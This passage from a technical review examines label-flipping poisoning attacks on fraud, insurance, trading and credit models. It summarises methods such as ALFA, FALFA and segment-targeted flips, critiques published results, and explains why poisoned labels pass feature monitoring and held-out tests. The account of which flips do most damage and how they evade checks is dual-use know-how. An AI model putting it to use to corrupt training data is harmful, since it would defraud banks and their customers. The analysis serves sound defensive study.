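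The bank now lets through a gift-card payment with a 40 percent chance of fraud, because it scores only 0.08, but flags a hotel payment with a 12 percent chance, which scores 0.12. Reviewing cases by rank no longer helps, since the hotel payment ranks higher. The bank also can't correct the error with one new threshold. To catch the gift-card payments it used to catch, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.02, which would also flag every other payment with more than a 2 percent chance of fraud.

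The order within the gift-card segment remains correct because all its scores shrink by the same factor, but comparisons between segments go wrong. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which studies biased labels in medical data, measures these two kinds of ranking separately. Within-group AUC compares positive and negative cases from the same group, and cross-group AUC compares a positive case from one group with a negative case from another. In the ideal case of the gift-card example, within-group AUC would stay the same and cross-group AUC would fall.

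The attack works this well only if the model can identify the segment from its features. If the bank's data did not record the type of merchant or anything closely related to it, the model would spread the effect of the missing frauds over all similar-looking payments, and the outcome would be closer to Case A. A detailed feature set usually makes a fraud model more accurate, but it also lets the model learn a false rule about a narrow group.

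Accidental errors can be concentrated too, but often in a less harmful pattern, because people tend to mislabel cases that are hard to judge. Menon and colleagues prove that errors leave the ranking of cases unchanged if they are most common where the true probability is near one half and become rarer towards 0 and 1, subject to a condition on how the error rates of the two classes differ. They tested this kind of noise on images of handwritten digits, after removing images that a straight boundary could not separate clearly. With about 12 percent of labels flipped, mostly on ambiguous images, a simple linear model still told 0 from 9 correctly 98.5 percent of the time. With 27 percent flipped, it was correct 90 percent of the time.

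An attacker does not have to follow this pattern. Suppose an attacker takes the obvious frauds, payments with a true fraud probability of 0.9, and relabels 80 percent of them as legitimate, but leaves the doubtful payments alone. A model trained on these labels would score the obvious frauds at 0.18, below doubtful payments with a true probability of 0.3. A careless investigator would rarely produce such labels, because people usually label obvious frauds correctly.

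### Choosing the most harmful flips

So far the attacker has picked records at random, within a class or a segment. To do the most damage with a fixed budget, an attacker must predict how the model will respond to each set of flips. This is a bi-level optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses which labels to flip at the upper level and the victim trains a model on the result at the lower level. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) measures the damage as the model's average loss on separate validation cases, whereas the earlier definition used the original training labels.

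The attacker can't solve the upper level without working through the lower one, because each candidate set of flips produces a different model, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 records out of 100. Xiao and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. All the attacks in this literature are therefore approximations, and a better attack may always exist.

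Paudice and colleagues use a greedy search that flips each label in turn, retrains the model, measures the error on the validation cases, and keeps the single flip that raises that error most. It then repeats the process with that flip in place. Choosing 20 flips among 100 records takes 1,810 rounds of training. They tested the search on a linear classifier with three public datasets, covering breast tumours, handwritten digits and spam, using 100 training records each time. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the error rate rose by factors of 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. In the running example, choosing 6,000 flips among a million records would take about six billion rounds, so this version is mainly useful for studying worst cases on small datasets.

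The upper level can also represent narrower goals. If the attacker measures loss only on payments to gift-card shops, the same formulation describes the subpopulation attack from the previous section.

### Attacks on support vector machines

Early work focused on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. A mathematical function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve. According to *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021), one of the first studies, from 2011, found that randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 25 percent on synthetic data. This left open how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing which labels to flip.

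In a paper submitted to a journal in 2014, Xiao and colleagues compare four ways of choosing which labels to flip. The first, called ALFA (adversarial label flip attack), looks for labels that the original classifier would fit badly but a retrained one would fit well. It starts with a classifier trained on the true labels. It then alternates between retraining the classifier on the current flips and, with that classifier held fixed, picking the flips that most widen the gap between the two classifiers' losses, until the flips stop changing. Standard software can solve each step, but alternating between them may not find the best set of flips.

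The second method treats labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them in the direction that increases the error fastest, and converts the largest changes into flips. The third chooses flips to rotate the boundary as far as possible from its original angle. It gives priority to records that the SVM classifies confidently, since flipping them forces the boundary to move. The fourth grows clusters of flips that do more harm together than separately.

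On a synthetic dataset with a curved boundary, the researchers flipped 20 of 200 training labels. The SVM's test error rose from 2.5 percent to 21.75 percent with the cluster method and 14.6 percent with ALFA. Random flipping raised it to only 5.9 percent, even though the researchers kept the most harmful of ten random draws. Flipping the records farthest from the boundary, where the model is most confident, raised it to only 2.9 percent. Choosing confident cases is therefore not enough, and the flips have to work in combination.

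They also took 500 training records from each of five public datasets, none of them financial. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the four methods brought the error close to 50 percent on most of the datasets, about as bad as tossing a coin. With random flips and the two simple distance rules, the error hardly reached 30 percent. Curved boundaries gave no protection, although earlier theory had recommended certain kernels as a defence against altered training data. That theory concerned attackers who can push feature values to extremes. An attacker who changes only labels can bend a flexible boundary in the wrong places.

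### FALFA and tabular data

Most later work dealt with images and text, but banks mainly use tabular data. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) adapted ALFA to neural networks and called the result FALFA. It applies to any classifier trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss.

The attack again looks for labels that a poisoned model fits well and the clean model fits badly. It is fast because, once both models have scored a record, the logistic loss is a straight-line function of the record's label, so each possible flip adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the attacker's total. If the clean model scores a past fraud at 0.9 and the current poisoned model scores it at 0.6, changing its label to "legitimate" improves that total by about 1.79. Finding the set of flips with the best total within the budget is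 a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. FALFA then retrains the poisoned model on the new labels, updates the amounts and repeats, typically settling after two rounds.

Chang and colleagues tested FALFA on ten public tables with between 455 and 1,600 training records and 4 to 40 features. One table contained Australian credit applications, and others covered subjects such as the age of shellfish and radio signals from pulsars. At a flip budget of 10 percent of all records, random flips lowered the neural network's accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points. FALFA lowered it by an average of 7.6 points, with a range from 2.3 to 11.6, and ALFA, for which the researchers chose the flips using an SVM, lowered it by 7.4. Chosen flips clearly did much more damage than random ones, but FALFA was hardly more damaging than the older ALFA.

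FALFA's advantage was speed. On the slowest dataset it took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406, though ALFA's times varied widely between runs. On the breast-cancer data the times were 5 and 7 seconds. Chang and colleagues estimate that the work in the linear programme grows with the number of records to the power of 2.5. Extrapolated from their slowest dataset, a million records would take about 15 years. This offers banks little reassurance, because Vasu and colleagues show for a closely related attack that sorting the records gives the same answer as the linear programme when every flip counts equally towards the attacker's limit, and sorting a million records takes little time.

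### Why a poisoned dataset can look easy

Random flips make a dataset harder to fit because they give similar records contradictory labels. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, random flips reduced training accuracy on the noisy labels and test accuracy on clean ones at about the same rate. Under the FALFA attack, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed level or even rose, because the attacker's objective favors labels that the new model can fit.

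A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten past borrowers, ordered from the lowest debt to the highest, have these outcomes, with R for repaid and D for defaulted:

R R R D R D R D D D

A model that may use only one cut-off on debt can get at most eight right. If an attacker relabels the fourth, sixth and eighth borrowers as "repaid", the data become:

R R R R R R R R D D

A cut-off after the eighth borrower now fits all ten labels. Training accuracy has risen from 80 to 100 percent, but the new rule matches only seven of the ten true outcomes. An analyst who saw only the second row might conclude that debt predicts default perfectly and that the data need no further checks.

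The effect was strongest on hard problems. On a table of yeast proteins, the classifiers averaged only 66 percent test accuracy even with clean labels. Further flips could do little harm there, so the attack went on improving the fit to the poisoned labels instead. Chang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to disguise a highly skewed dataset as an easy one. Their evidence for skewed data is thin, because positive cases made up between 44 and 77 percent of their tables, compared with 2 percent in the running example. They also note that comparing accuracy on clean and poisoned data would expose the attack, but this requires labels that the attacker has not touched.

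### What each method requires

The methods differ mostly in what the attacker has to know.

| Method | Knowledge | Labels the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips within a class (Cases A and B) | Current labels | A random share of each chosen class |
| Flips in one segment | Current labels and the features that identify the segment | Those in the segment |
| Xiao and colleagues | All training data and the exact classifier | Any, up to the budget |
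| Paudice and colleagues | All training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function, plus separate validation cases | Any, up to the budget |
| Chang and colleagues | All training data and the model's architecture | Any, up to the budget |
| Vasu and colleagues | All training data and the features, plus genuine validation cases, but not the type of model | Any, up to the budget |

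Vasu and colleagues relax the most demanding requirement, that the attacker know the model. Their attacker uses a substitute model to choose which labels to flip and hopes that the flips also harm the real one. On a spam dataset with 30 percent of labels flipped, flips chosen against logistic regression produced an error of 46 percent on logistic regression itself and 63 percent on naive Bayes, a different kind of classifier. On a wine dataset, the same approach produced an error of 51 percent on logistic regression but only 10 percent on naive Bayes. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can therefore do great damage or very little, and may not be able to predict which.

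In another experiment, on a malware dataset, flipping the labels of records that the attack tended to select counted double against the attacker's budget. The attacker then needed about twice the budget to cause a similar error. The comparison is weak because the classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time before the attack.

In all four optimised attacks, the attacker can still pick from the entire training set, whereas the contractor in the earlier example could reach only a tenth of the alerts.

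The budgets are also hard to apply to rare events. These papers report their main results at budgets of 10 to 30 percent of all records. In the running example, 10 percent would be 100,000 labels, five times the number of frauds. Case A's budget of 0.6 percent would allow about ten flips in the largest FALFA table.

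## What experiments on financial data have found

Most of the damage described in the previous section was to models trained on small tables of data about subjects such as tumours, spam and shellfish. Other researchers have attacked models of share prices, insurance claims, card payments and bank transfers. Their data and methods differ too much for an average of the results to be meaningful, and some of the published figures do not hold up when checked.

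### A trading model for one stock

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that learns when to buy and sell Google shares. They used daily prices from 2006 to 2018, training the model on the years up to 2014 and testing it on the rest. Each record is a window of 30 daily price changes, labelled "buy" or "sell" based on the price 14 days later. The model is a small convolutional neural network, which slides short filters along the sequence of prices to find recurring patterns.

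The researchers first trained a model on the true labels and used a trading simulation to calculate the profit or loss on each training window. They then swapped the labels of the least profitable 10 percent, roughly 200 windows, and trained a new model. The simulation appears to trade on the first model's predictions. If so, the least profitable windows are those where that model predicted the wrong direction before a large price move, and the swapped labels train the second model to make the same wrong predictions.

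Over the test years, a simulated profit of $2,748 turned into a loss of $915. The logistic loss rose from 2.65 to 5.8, but accuracy fell only slightly. The researchers suggest that the measures diverged because accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, while profit gives more weight to the costly ones.

The paper reports only one clean and one poisoned model, so it is uncertain how much of this change the flips caused. In its other experiments, a clean model with the same design had a loss of 4.95 instead of 2.65. Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference to the random weights from which training starts. Chance alone therefore changed the loss by 2.30, compared with a change of 3.15 after the attack. The researchers also did not try flipping a random 10 percent of labels, so the experiment can't show whether choosing windows by profit made the attack more damaging.

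The clean model was weak. A model that assigned every window a 50% probability would have a logistic loss of 0.69. If the clean model's reported loss of 2.65 is an average per prediction, as is usual, the model was often confident and wrong, and much of its profit may have been due to luck.

In the same paper, tampering with prices at prediction time raised the loss more than flipping labels did. Shifting every daily price change by about $4.50, the average size of such a change, raised the loss from 4.95 to 18.72. But an attacker would have to move the market or corrupt the price feed to do this, so the researchers expect label flips to be more cost-effective.

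The experiment is also an imperfect guide to credit, fraud and AML models. Its "buy" and "sell" labels follow from public prices, so a firm could recalculate every label and find the swapped ones. The firm could not do this for labels based on an investigator's opinion of a transfer.

### What "more than 130%" measures

Zeng and colleagues write that flipping 10 percent of the samples in this experiment "increases losses by more than 130%". The clean model made a profit, so it had no trading losses to increase. The figure almost certainly comes from the change from a $2,748 profit to a $915 loss, a drop of $3,663, or 133 percent of the original profit. The logistic loss rose by 119 percent.

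This kind of percentage depends heavily on the starting profit. If the clean model had made $500 and the flips had cost the same $3,663, the figure would be 733 percent. It would be clearer to say that the flips coincided with a change from a modest simulated gain to a small simulated loss on one stock. The survey also describes the data as stock prices and futures returns, although Gallagher and colleagues used only Google's share price.

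### Insurance-fraud figures that conflict

The survey's other example is much closer to the models that banks and insurers use. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect fraud in one million insurance claims. After they flipped some labels at random, recall fell from 88 to 47 percent and the AUC from 0.95 to 0.72.

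According to the paper's methods section, the researchers flipped 5 percent of both fraud and non-fraud labels, but according to the results section, they flipped 5 percent of fraud labels. If 2 percent of the claims were frauds, the first version would mean 50,000 flips and the second 1,000. The results section also states that the flips significantly altered the balance between the classes, which fits only the first version, because removing one fraud label in twenty would hardly change the balance.

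The reported results also contradict one another. Accuracy depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the share of frauds in the test data, here called π:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

For the poisoned model, Kure and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.5 percent, a recall of 47 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent. This gives:

0.745 = 0.47π + 0.972(1 − π)

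Solving for π, the fraudulent share of test claims, gives 0.227/0.502, or about 0.45. In 1,000 test claims, about 452 would then be fraudulent. The model would correctly flag 212 of them and wrongly flag 15 of the 548 legitimate claims. Its precision would be 212 out of 227, or 93 percent, but the paper reports 38 percent. The clean model's figures are inconsistent in the same way.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
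|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 97.2 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Reported recall | 88 percent | 47 percent |
| Reported false-positive rate | 0.5 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Fraud share that these three figures imply | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| Precision that they imply | 98 percent | 93 percent |
| Reported precision | 79 percent | 38 percent |

Rounding does not explain the gap. The paper gives a margin of error for each figure, and even with the values in those margins that produce the lowest precision, the poisoned model's precision is still about 91 percent. The flipped labels also cannot explain why the implied fraud share more than doubles. If 20 percent of claims were fraudulent, flipping 5 percent of the labels in each class would raise the share labelled "fraud" to only 23 percent.

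The error is probably in the accuracy figures. The reported recall, precision and false-positive rates alone imply a fraud share of about 2 percent for the clean model and 3.5 percent for the poisoned one, which agree within the margins of error. With those shares, accuracy would have fallen from about 99 to 95 percent, not to the reported 74.5 percent. That figure also looks strange because, with a fraud share of 2 to 4 percent, a model that flagged nothing would be right at least 96 percent of the time. If the accuracy figures are wrong, the paper's separate score for legitimate claims, which falls from 0.98 to 0.85, must be wrong too.

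Errors in the test labels could explain the whole fall in recall from 88 to 47 percent, even if the model was undamaged. According to the paper, the researchers simulated the poisoning before they split the data into training and test sets, so the test labels would contain flips too. In Case B of the running example, where an attacker flips 5 percent of each class and 2 percent of payments are frauds, only 28 percent of the "fraud" labels are true. A perfect model tested against those labels would have a measured recall of 28 percent, because it would not flag the legitimate payments mislabeled as fraud.

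There is another reason to doubt that the flips did so much harm. A random forest normally picks the class with more votes, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In the ideal case, flipping labels at the same rate in both classes does not change decisions at that threshold. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, randomly flipping 10 percent of all labels lowered a neural network's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

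The abstract also claims that defences, including anomaly detection and adversarial training, restored accuracy by an average of 15 to 20 percent. The results section covers only clean and poisoned models, so the paper gives no evidence for this claim.

Zeng and colleagues repeat the fall in recall but not the accuracy or precision for the insurance data, so their readers can't see the conflict. They use the two experiments to contrast precise attacks with random ones. They say precise attacks are stealthier because they change fewer labels, and random attacks take less computation. But the precise attack changed 10 percent of labels, while they give 5 percent for the random one. The precise attack's extra computation is mainly testing the training windows and sorting them by profit, and sorting some 2,000 numbers takes a fraction of a second. The experiments also used different data, models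 and measures, so they can't show which attack does more damage for the share of labels it changes.

### Card fraud and the problem of rare cases

*A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks* (Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues, 2025) compares random label flips, "strategic" flips and a backdoor on a public dataset of card payments from September 2013. It tests them against three methods that combine many decision trees: random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. The attacks affected 5 percent of the frauds and 15 percent of the legitimate payments in the training data.

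The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises a model's precision at every level of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and one that ranks payments at random scores about the base rate, which is close to 0 for card fraud. The AUPRC is more sensitive than the AUC to false alarms when frauds are rare. If there are 100,000 legitimate payments, moving 100 of them above a fraud barely changes the AUC but can greatly reduce precision.

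AdaBoost did worst under strategic flips, with an AUPRC of 0.62, and random forest did best under the backdoor, with 0.89. Both the model and the attack differ between these results, so the gap does not show how much each contributed. The abstract gives no scores for the clean models, so the damage can't be calculated from these figures. Fashoto and colleagues conclude that strategic flips did the most harm of the three attacks, which agrees with the non-financial experiments, where chosen flips clearly did more harm than random ones.

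The size of the attack is hard to judge because the researchers also rebalanced the data with SMOTE, which creates extra records of the rare class by blending the features of real ones. The same flip rates can amount to a moderate attack or an overwhelming one, depending on whether the labels are flipped before or after this step. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 payments, 100 of them frauds, and the attack flips 5 percent of fraud labels and 15 percent of legitimate ones. If the flips come first, 95 frauds keep their label and 1,485 legitimate payments gain a false one, so 94 percent of the "fraud" labels are wrong. SMOTE would then mostly blend legitimate payments with one another and label the results fraud. If SMOTE comes first and raises the number of frauds to 9,900, the flips leave 9,405 correct "fraud" labels and 1,485 false ones, so only 14 percent are wrong.

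AdaBoost may have performed poorly because, after each round of training, it gives more weight to the records it misclassified. If someone relabels an obvious fraud as legitimate, the model keeps classifying it as fraud, which counts as an error. The record's weight then grows until the model fits the false label.

### Whether boosted trees resist wrong labels

Gradient-boosted trees matter more in practice than AdaBoost. Each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so they might also overfit to wrong labels, even though they don't reweight records as AdaBoost does. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, tested this with XGBoost on four public datasets (forest types, dry beans, census data and breast tumours). They changed between 10 and 60 percent of the training labels and tested the models on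 clean labels.

In the early rounds, the trees were fairly resistant to label errors. The model usually predicted the true class of a mislabelled record, because most similar records still had correct labels. Later trees gradually learned the errors. With 10 percent of the bean labels wrong, the model became as likely to predict a mislabelled record's wrong label as its true one after roughly 60 to 95 rounds, depending on the type of noise. The researchers therefore recommend early stopping, which ends training once further trees bring little improvement.

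The tree models were most resistant to symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. "Pair" noise, which always replaces one class with the same other class, did more damage. The datasets in this comparison had seven classes. At a noise rate of 30 percent, symmetric noise leaves 70 percent of a class's labels correct and gives each of the six wrong classes only 5 percent, while pair noise gives all 30 percent to a single wrong class. With only two classes, such as fraud and legitimate, there is one possible wrong label, so the two kinds of noise are identical and the extra resistance to symmetric noise doesn't carry over to a fraud model.

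Three other features of the experiment limit its usefulness to a bank. Eisenbürger and colleagues judged the models mainly by accuracy, but a model can keep its accuracy while its scores shift enough to change decisions at a threshold of 0.10. They also changed labels at the same rate in every class, so they did not test flips in only one direction. They ran each experiment only once, so they warn that some good results may be due to chance.

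Attackers can also choose patterns that trees learn easily. Scattered errors are hard for a tree to isolate because no short series of splits separates the mislabelled records from their neighbours. But if an attacker relabels most frauds at gift-card shops as legitimate, a single split on merchant type is enough. Early stopping should help much less here, since the model can learn such a simple pattern in its first few trees.

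Luo, Quan and Xu (2023) take a less favorable view of boosted trees in *Robust-GBDT*, describing them as very accurate when labels are clean or nearly clean but sensitive to large amounts of noise. They attribute this sensitivity partly to the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. If a model scores a past fraud at 0.99 but the record is labeled "legitimate", that record adds more than 450 times as much to the total loss as it would with the correct label, which strongly pushes the next trees to fit the error. Luo and colleagues therefore propose a different loss function.

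Both views could be right if the effect of label errors depends on the number of trees. A model may ignore most scattered errors if training stops early, but learn them over hundreds of rounds. A lender can't predict how its own model would behave just from knowing which method it uses.

### Missed frauds that become training data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, simulates an attack by outsiders who, unlike the attackers described so far, can't edit labels. These criminals have taken control of bank customers' devices or login details. They watch each victim's transfers, design frauds that resemble them, and test these on a substitute model trained on other bank data. If the substitute flags a fraud, they lower the amount and try again. They send the frauds that pass to the bank. When they know little about the bank's system,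 only about one candidate in nine passes the test.

If the bank's model also misses the transfer, it enters the next training set with the label "legitimate". The bank retrains every one or two weeks, and the criminals try larger amounts. This attack injects records, and the researchers state that their attacker cannot influence labels because the institution assigns them. But the wrong labels have the same effect as one-sided flips from "fraud" to "legitimate".

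The data came from an Italian bank, with transfers from 2012 and 2013 used for the criminals' substitute model and 475,767 transfers from 2014 and 2015 used for the bank's own models. The legitimate transfers were real, but most of the frauds, which made up about 1 percent of the total, were artificial. Before the attack, six detection systems caught between 90 and 94 percent of the frauds in the test data, but only 12 to 21 percent of the transfers they flagged were fraudulent. The researchers had tuned these systems to accept many false alarms.

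Each simulated attack targeted 30 victims over two months, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs. The table gives the amounts stolen when the criminals aimed for quick gains and the bank retrained every two weeks. The active-learning system combines a random forest with a method that looks for unusual transfers.

| Detection system | Stolen, no knowledge of the system | Victims protected, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
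|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84 percent | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91 percent | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70 percent | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71 percent | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60 percent | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57 percent | €1,029,231 |

With full knowledge, the criminals can test every fraud on an exact copy of the bank's model, so by design the bank never catches them. In the more realistic case, they stole over five times as much when the bank used a support vector machine as when it used a random forest. Undetected frauds never exceeded 0.05 percent of all transactions in any simulation, far below the 5 or 10 percent of labels poisoned in the other experiments.

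It is less clear that the poisoning caused these losses. Every simulation used one of the two retraining schedules, and without a model that never retrains for comparison, the effect of wrong labels cannot be separated from that of ordinary evasion. The amounts stolen grew by an average of 21 to 128 percent a week when the criminals lacked full knowledge, but their strategies required each new round of frauds to be at least 20 to 40 percent larger than the last, so some growth would have occurred even against an unchanged model.

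Retraining more often generally made no substantial difference, which suggests that the attacks succeeded mainly through evasion. The neural network was an exception when the criminals had full knowledge. They stole between about €729,000 and €914,000 when the bank retrained it weekly, compared with €461,000 to €555,000 when the bank retrained it every two weeks. Frequent retraining on missed frauds probably helped the attack in that case.

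The simulation also assumes that victims don't complain. The bank protects a victim only when its detection system flags a fraud, even though attackers without knowledge of the system steal an average of about €11,700 per victim in the worst case. Paladini and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But many customers would surely notice such a loss within two months, and a complaint would let the bank stop the thefts and correct the labels. In the card data described earlier, the bank blocked most compromised cards within ten days. The attack would work better with small amounts, or with customers who rarely check their accounts, but it would also earn less.

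### Credit and money laundering

The only evidence in these sources on label flipping in credit comes from one small, fairly balanced dataset of Australian credit applications, one of ten on which Chang and colleagues tested FALFA. The results could be very different for a loan book in which 2 percent of borrowers default.

Zeng and colleagues describe a stronger experiment on loans, in which Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked the features rather than the labels. The experiment used Lending Club data in a form of federated learning where one institution holds the labels and another holds only some of the features. The institution without labels guessed them from the size of the training signals it received, then planted a trigger in its own features. The trigger worked more than 90 percent of the time, and the model's AUC on normal loans stayed about the same. The experiment shows that loan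 models are vulnerable to a partner's features, but because the labels stayed correct, it doesn't show how the models respond to changed labels.

In other cases, the survey extends results from quite different data to credit and AML. In one attack, injected records raised a model's error rate from 0 to 30 percent over 15 rounds. The experiment used artificial data with two features, but the survey states that the method transfers to models of credit default. It makes a similar claim about AML for an attack on clustering, which sorts unlabelled records into groups, although researchers had tested that attack on images and text. The attacks could transfer, but whether they do depends on conditions absent from the original experiments, such as rare positive cases, delayed labels and investigators who see only part of the data.

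None of the experiments described here flips AML labels or uses a graph model, which scores an account partly by its links to other accounts. Label flips could affect such a model differently, because a wrong label on an account with hundreds of connections might change the scores of many more accounts than the same label on an isolated account. A flip budget stated only as a share of labels would not reflect this difference.

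Researchers would also have trouble measuring the damage in an AML experiment. Those who attacked card and insurance models could compare predictions with labels they assumed were true before the attack, but an AML team has mostly its own investigators' opinions. Fremtind's last test period had 29 reported cases, so one more missed case would lower recall by 3.4 percentage points. If an attack made the model miss two or three more cases, researchers could not easily distinguish its effect from chance.

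## Why the errors are hard to notice

A poisoned model is hidden only from particular checks. A check misses an error if the error changes its result by no more than the ordinary variation from month to month. For example, when a model misses more frauds, fraud losses rise, but the number of blank fields in the database stays the same. Calling an attack "stealthy" therefore means little without naming the check it passes.

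A change in the data can also go unnoticed while the errors in the model's decisions are noticed, or the reverse. In Case B of the running example, where an attacker flips the labels of a random 5 percent of each class, every record still looks like an ordinary payment with an ordinary label. But the bank's alerts nearly double, so its staff would soon suspect that something was wrong with the decisions. If an intruder instead relabels thousands of frauds in one night, the database log may record every edit, while the next model passes all its tests.

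### Monitoring the features

Banks commonly compare the features of new cases with those in the training data. One widely used measure, the population stability index, sorts a feature such as income into bands and compares the share of cases in each band at two dates. Flipping labels doesn't move any case to a different band, so the index stays the same. Menon and colleagues define label corruption as a change in the probability of each label given the features, while the distribution of the features stays fixed.

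Checks for missing fields, duplicates and impossible values do not catch wrong labels, because a two-class label has only two possible values and both are normal. Eisenbürger and colleagues note that wrong labels are typically harder to detect than errors in features. An altered income, for example, may be implausibly high or conflict with a payslip.

Monitoring a model's scores can miss the poisoning. In Case A, where the attacker relabels 30 percent of the frauds as legitimate, the average score falls from 0.020 to 0.014. But banks often compare a model's current scores with the scores it gave when they built it. The poisoned model scored low from the start, so this comparison shows no shift. Banks would see the fall only if they compared the new model with the one it replaced.

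### Testing on held-out cases

Before a bank uses a model, it tests the model on labelled cases kept out of training. The training and test cases usually come from the same records. If an attacker changed the labels before the bank split the data, the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

The attack on gift-card payments shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose the test data include 1,000 gift-card payments, each with a 40 percent chance of being fraudulent. About 400 are frauds, but the attacker has relabelled 80 percent of them, so only about 80 are still labelled as fraud. The poisoned model gives each payment a score of 0.08. It passes a calibration check, which compares scores with recorded fraud rates, because 8 percent of the payments have a fraud label. A model trained on clean labels would score the same payments at 0.40 and appear to overstate the risk fivefold,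 so a bank relying on this check would choose the poisoned model.

Random label flips are easy to notice when the test labels are reliable. When Eisenbürger and colleagues changed 30 percent of the training labels, their boosted trees were at first about 30 percentage points less accurate on the noisy training labels than on the clean test labels. This gap would disappear if the test labels were equally corrupted, since both accuracies would be low. Deliberately chosen flips, such as FALFA's, are even harder to notice this way because they can make the training data look easy to fit.

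### How wrong labels change the measured AUC

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact formula for how random label errors change a fixed model's measured AUC. The formula uses α, the share of recorded frauds that are really legitimate, and β, the share of recorded legitimate payments that are really frauds. The flip rates a and b used earlier are instead shares of the true classes. In Case B, a is only 0.05, but α is 0.72 because the false fraud labels outnumber the true ones.

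An analyst measuring the AUC in effect picks at random one payment recorded as fraud and one recorded as legitimate, then checks which has the higher score. There are four possibilities.

| Recorded fraud is really | Recorded legitimate payment is really | Probability of this pair | Chance that the recorded fraud scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Legitimate | (1 − α)(1 − β) | AUC |
| Fraud | Fraud | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
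| Legitimate | Legitimate | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| Legitimate | Fraud | αβ | 1 − AUC |

When both payments belong to the same true class, either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × AUC + (α + β)/2

Suppose the model's true AUC is 0.95. In Case A, all the recorded frauds are real, so α is 0. Of the 986,000 payments recorded as legitimate, 6,000 are frauds, so β is 0.0061, and the measured AUC is about 0.947. In Case B, 49,000 of the 68,000 recorded frauds are legitimate payments, so α is 0.721. Of the 932,000 payments recorded as legitimate, 1,000 are frauds, so β is 0.0011. The measured AUC is then about 0.63, and even a perfect model would reach only 0.64 on these labels.

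The fall of 0.003 in Case A would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the bank tested on a fifth of the records, the test sample would include about 2,800 recorded frauds. By a standard approximation, an unchanged model's AUC would typically vary by about 0.003 between samples of that size.

Neither fall is evidence that the model got worse, because the formula changes only the test labels. In the ideal case described earlier, a model retrained on uniformly flipped labels also keeps its ranking, so its true AUC is still 0.95, and the AUC in Case B makes a good ranking look poor. This casts further doubt on the insurance experiment, in which the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.72. If 5 percent of the claims were frauds, flipping 5 percent of the test labels in each class would produce the same fall even if the model were unharmed.

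The formula holds only if the wrong labels within each class are random. In the gift-card attack they are not, because the relabelled frauds all belong to a segment that the poisoned model scores low. With enough data and flexibility, the poisoned model ranks cases by their recorded labels as well as any model can, so its measured AUC is at least as high as a clean model's on the same labels.

### Accuracy, recall and the recorded fraud rate

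The four groups of payments in the running example show what a bank would see if it tested its model on labels with the same flips. The threshold is 0.10 throughout.

| | Before the attack | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fraud rate | 2.0 percent | 1.4 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Payments flagged | 60,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 94.4 percent | 98.4 percent | 86.0 percent |
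| Recall on the recorded labels | 60 percent | 30 percent | 28 percent |
| True recall | 60 percent | 30 percent | 75 percent |

In Case A, the new model misses 6,000 more frauds, but the bank raises 44,000 fewer false alarms. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so it rises. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the new model was a clear improvement.

*Poisoned Acoustics* states the weakness of accuracy as a general rule. If a model fails completely on one class, overall accuracy falls by at most that class's share of the data. If 2 percent of payments were frauds, a model that missed every fraud would lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. The paper says this limit holds for any attack method, but it holds only if the model does no worse on the other classes. In Case B, accuracy on the true labels falls from 94.4 to 90 percent, more than twice the supposed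 limit, because the errors are mainly on legitimate payments.

The paper's results are a little odd, because overall accuracy did not change when the poisoned model mistook nearly all trucks for cars. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, accuracy should have fallen by 2 or 3 points. The clean model may already have been confusing trucks with other vehicles. The paper's advice to check a table of errors for each class is still sound, because the table would reveal the attack if the test labels are right.

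Recall on the recorded labels is more useful than accuracy, but it too depends on which labels are wrong. From the error rates that Menon and colleagues give in their 2015 paper, it follows that:

measured recall = (1 − α) × true recall + α × false-positive rate

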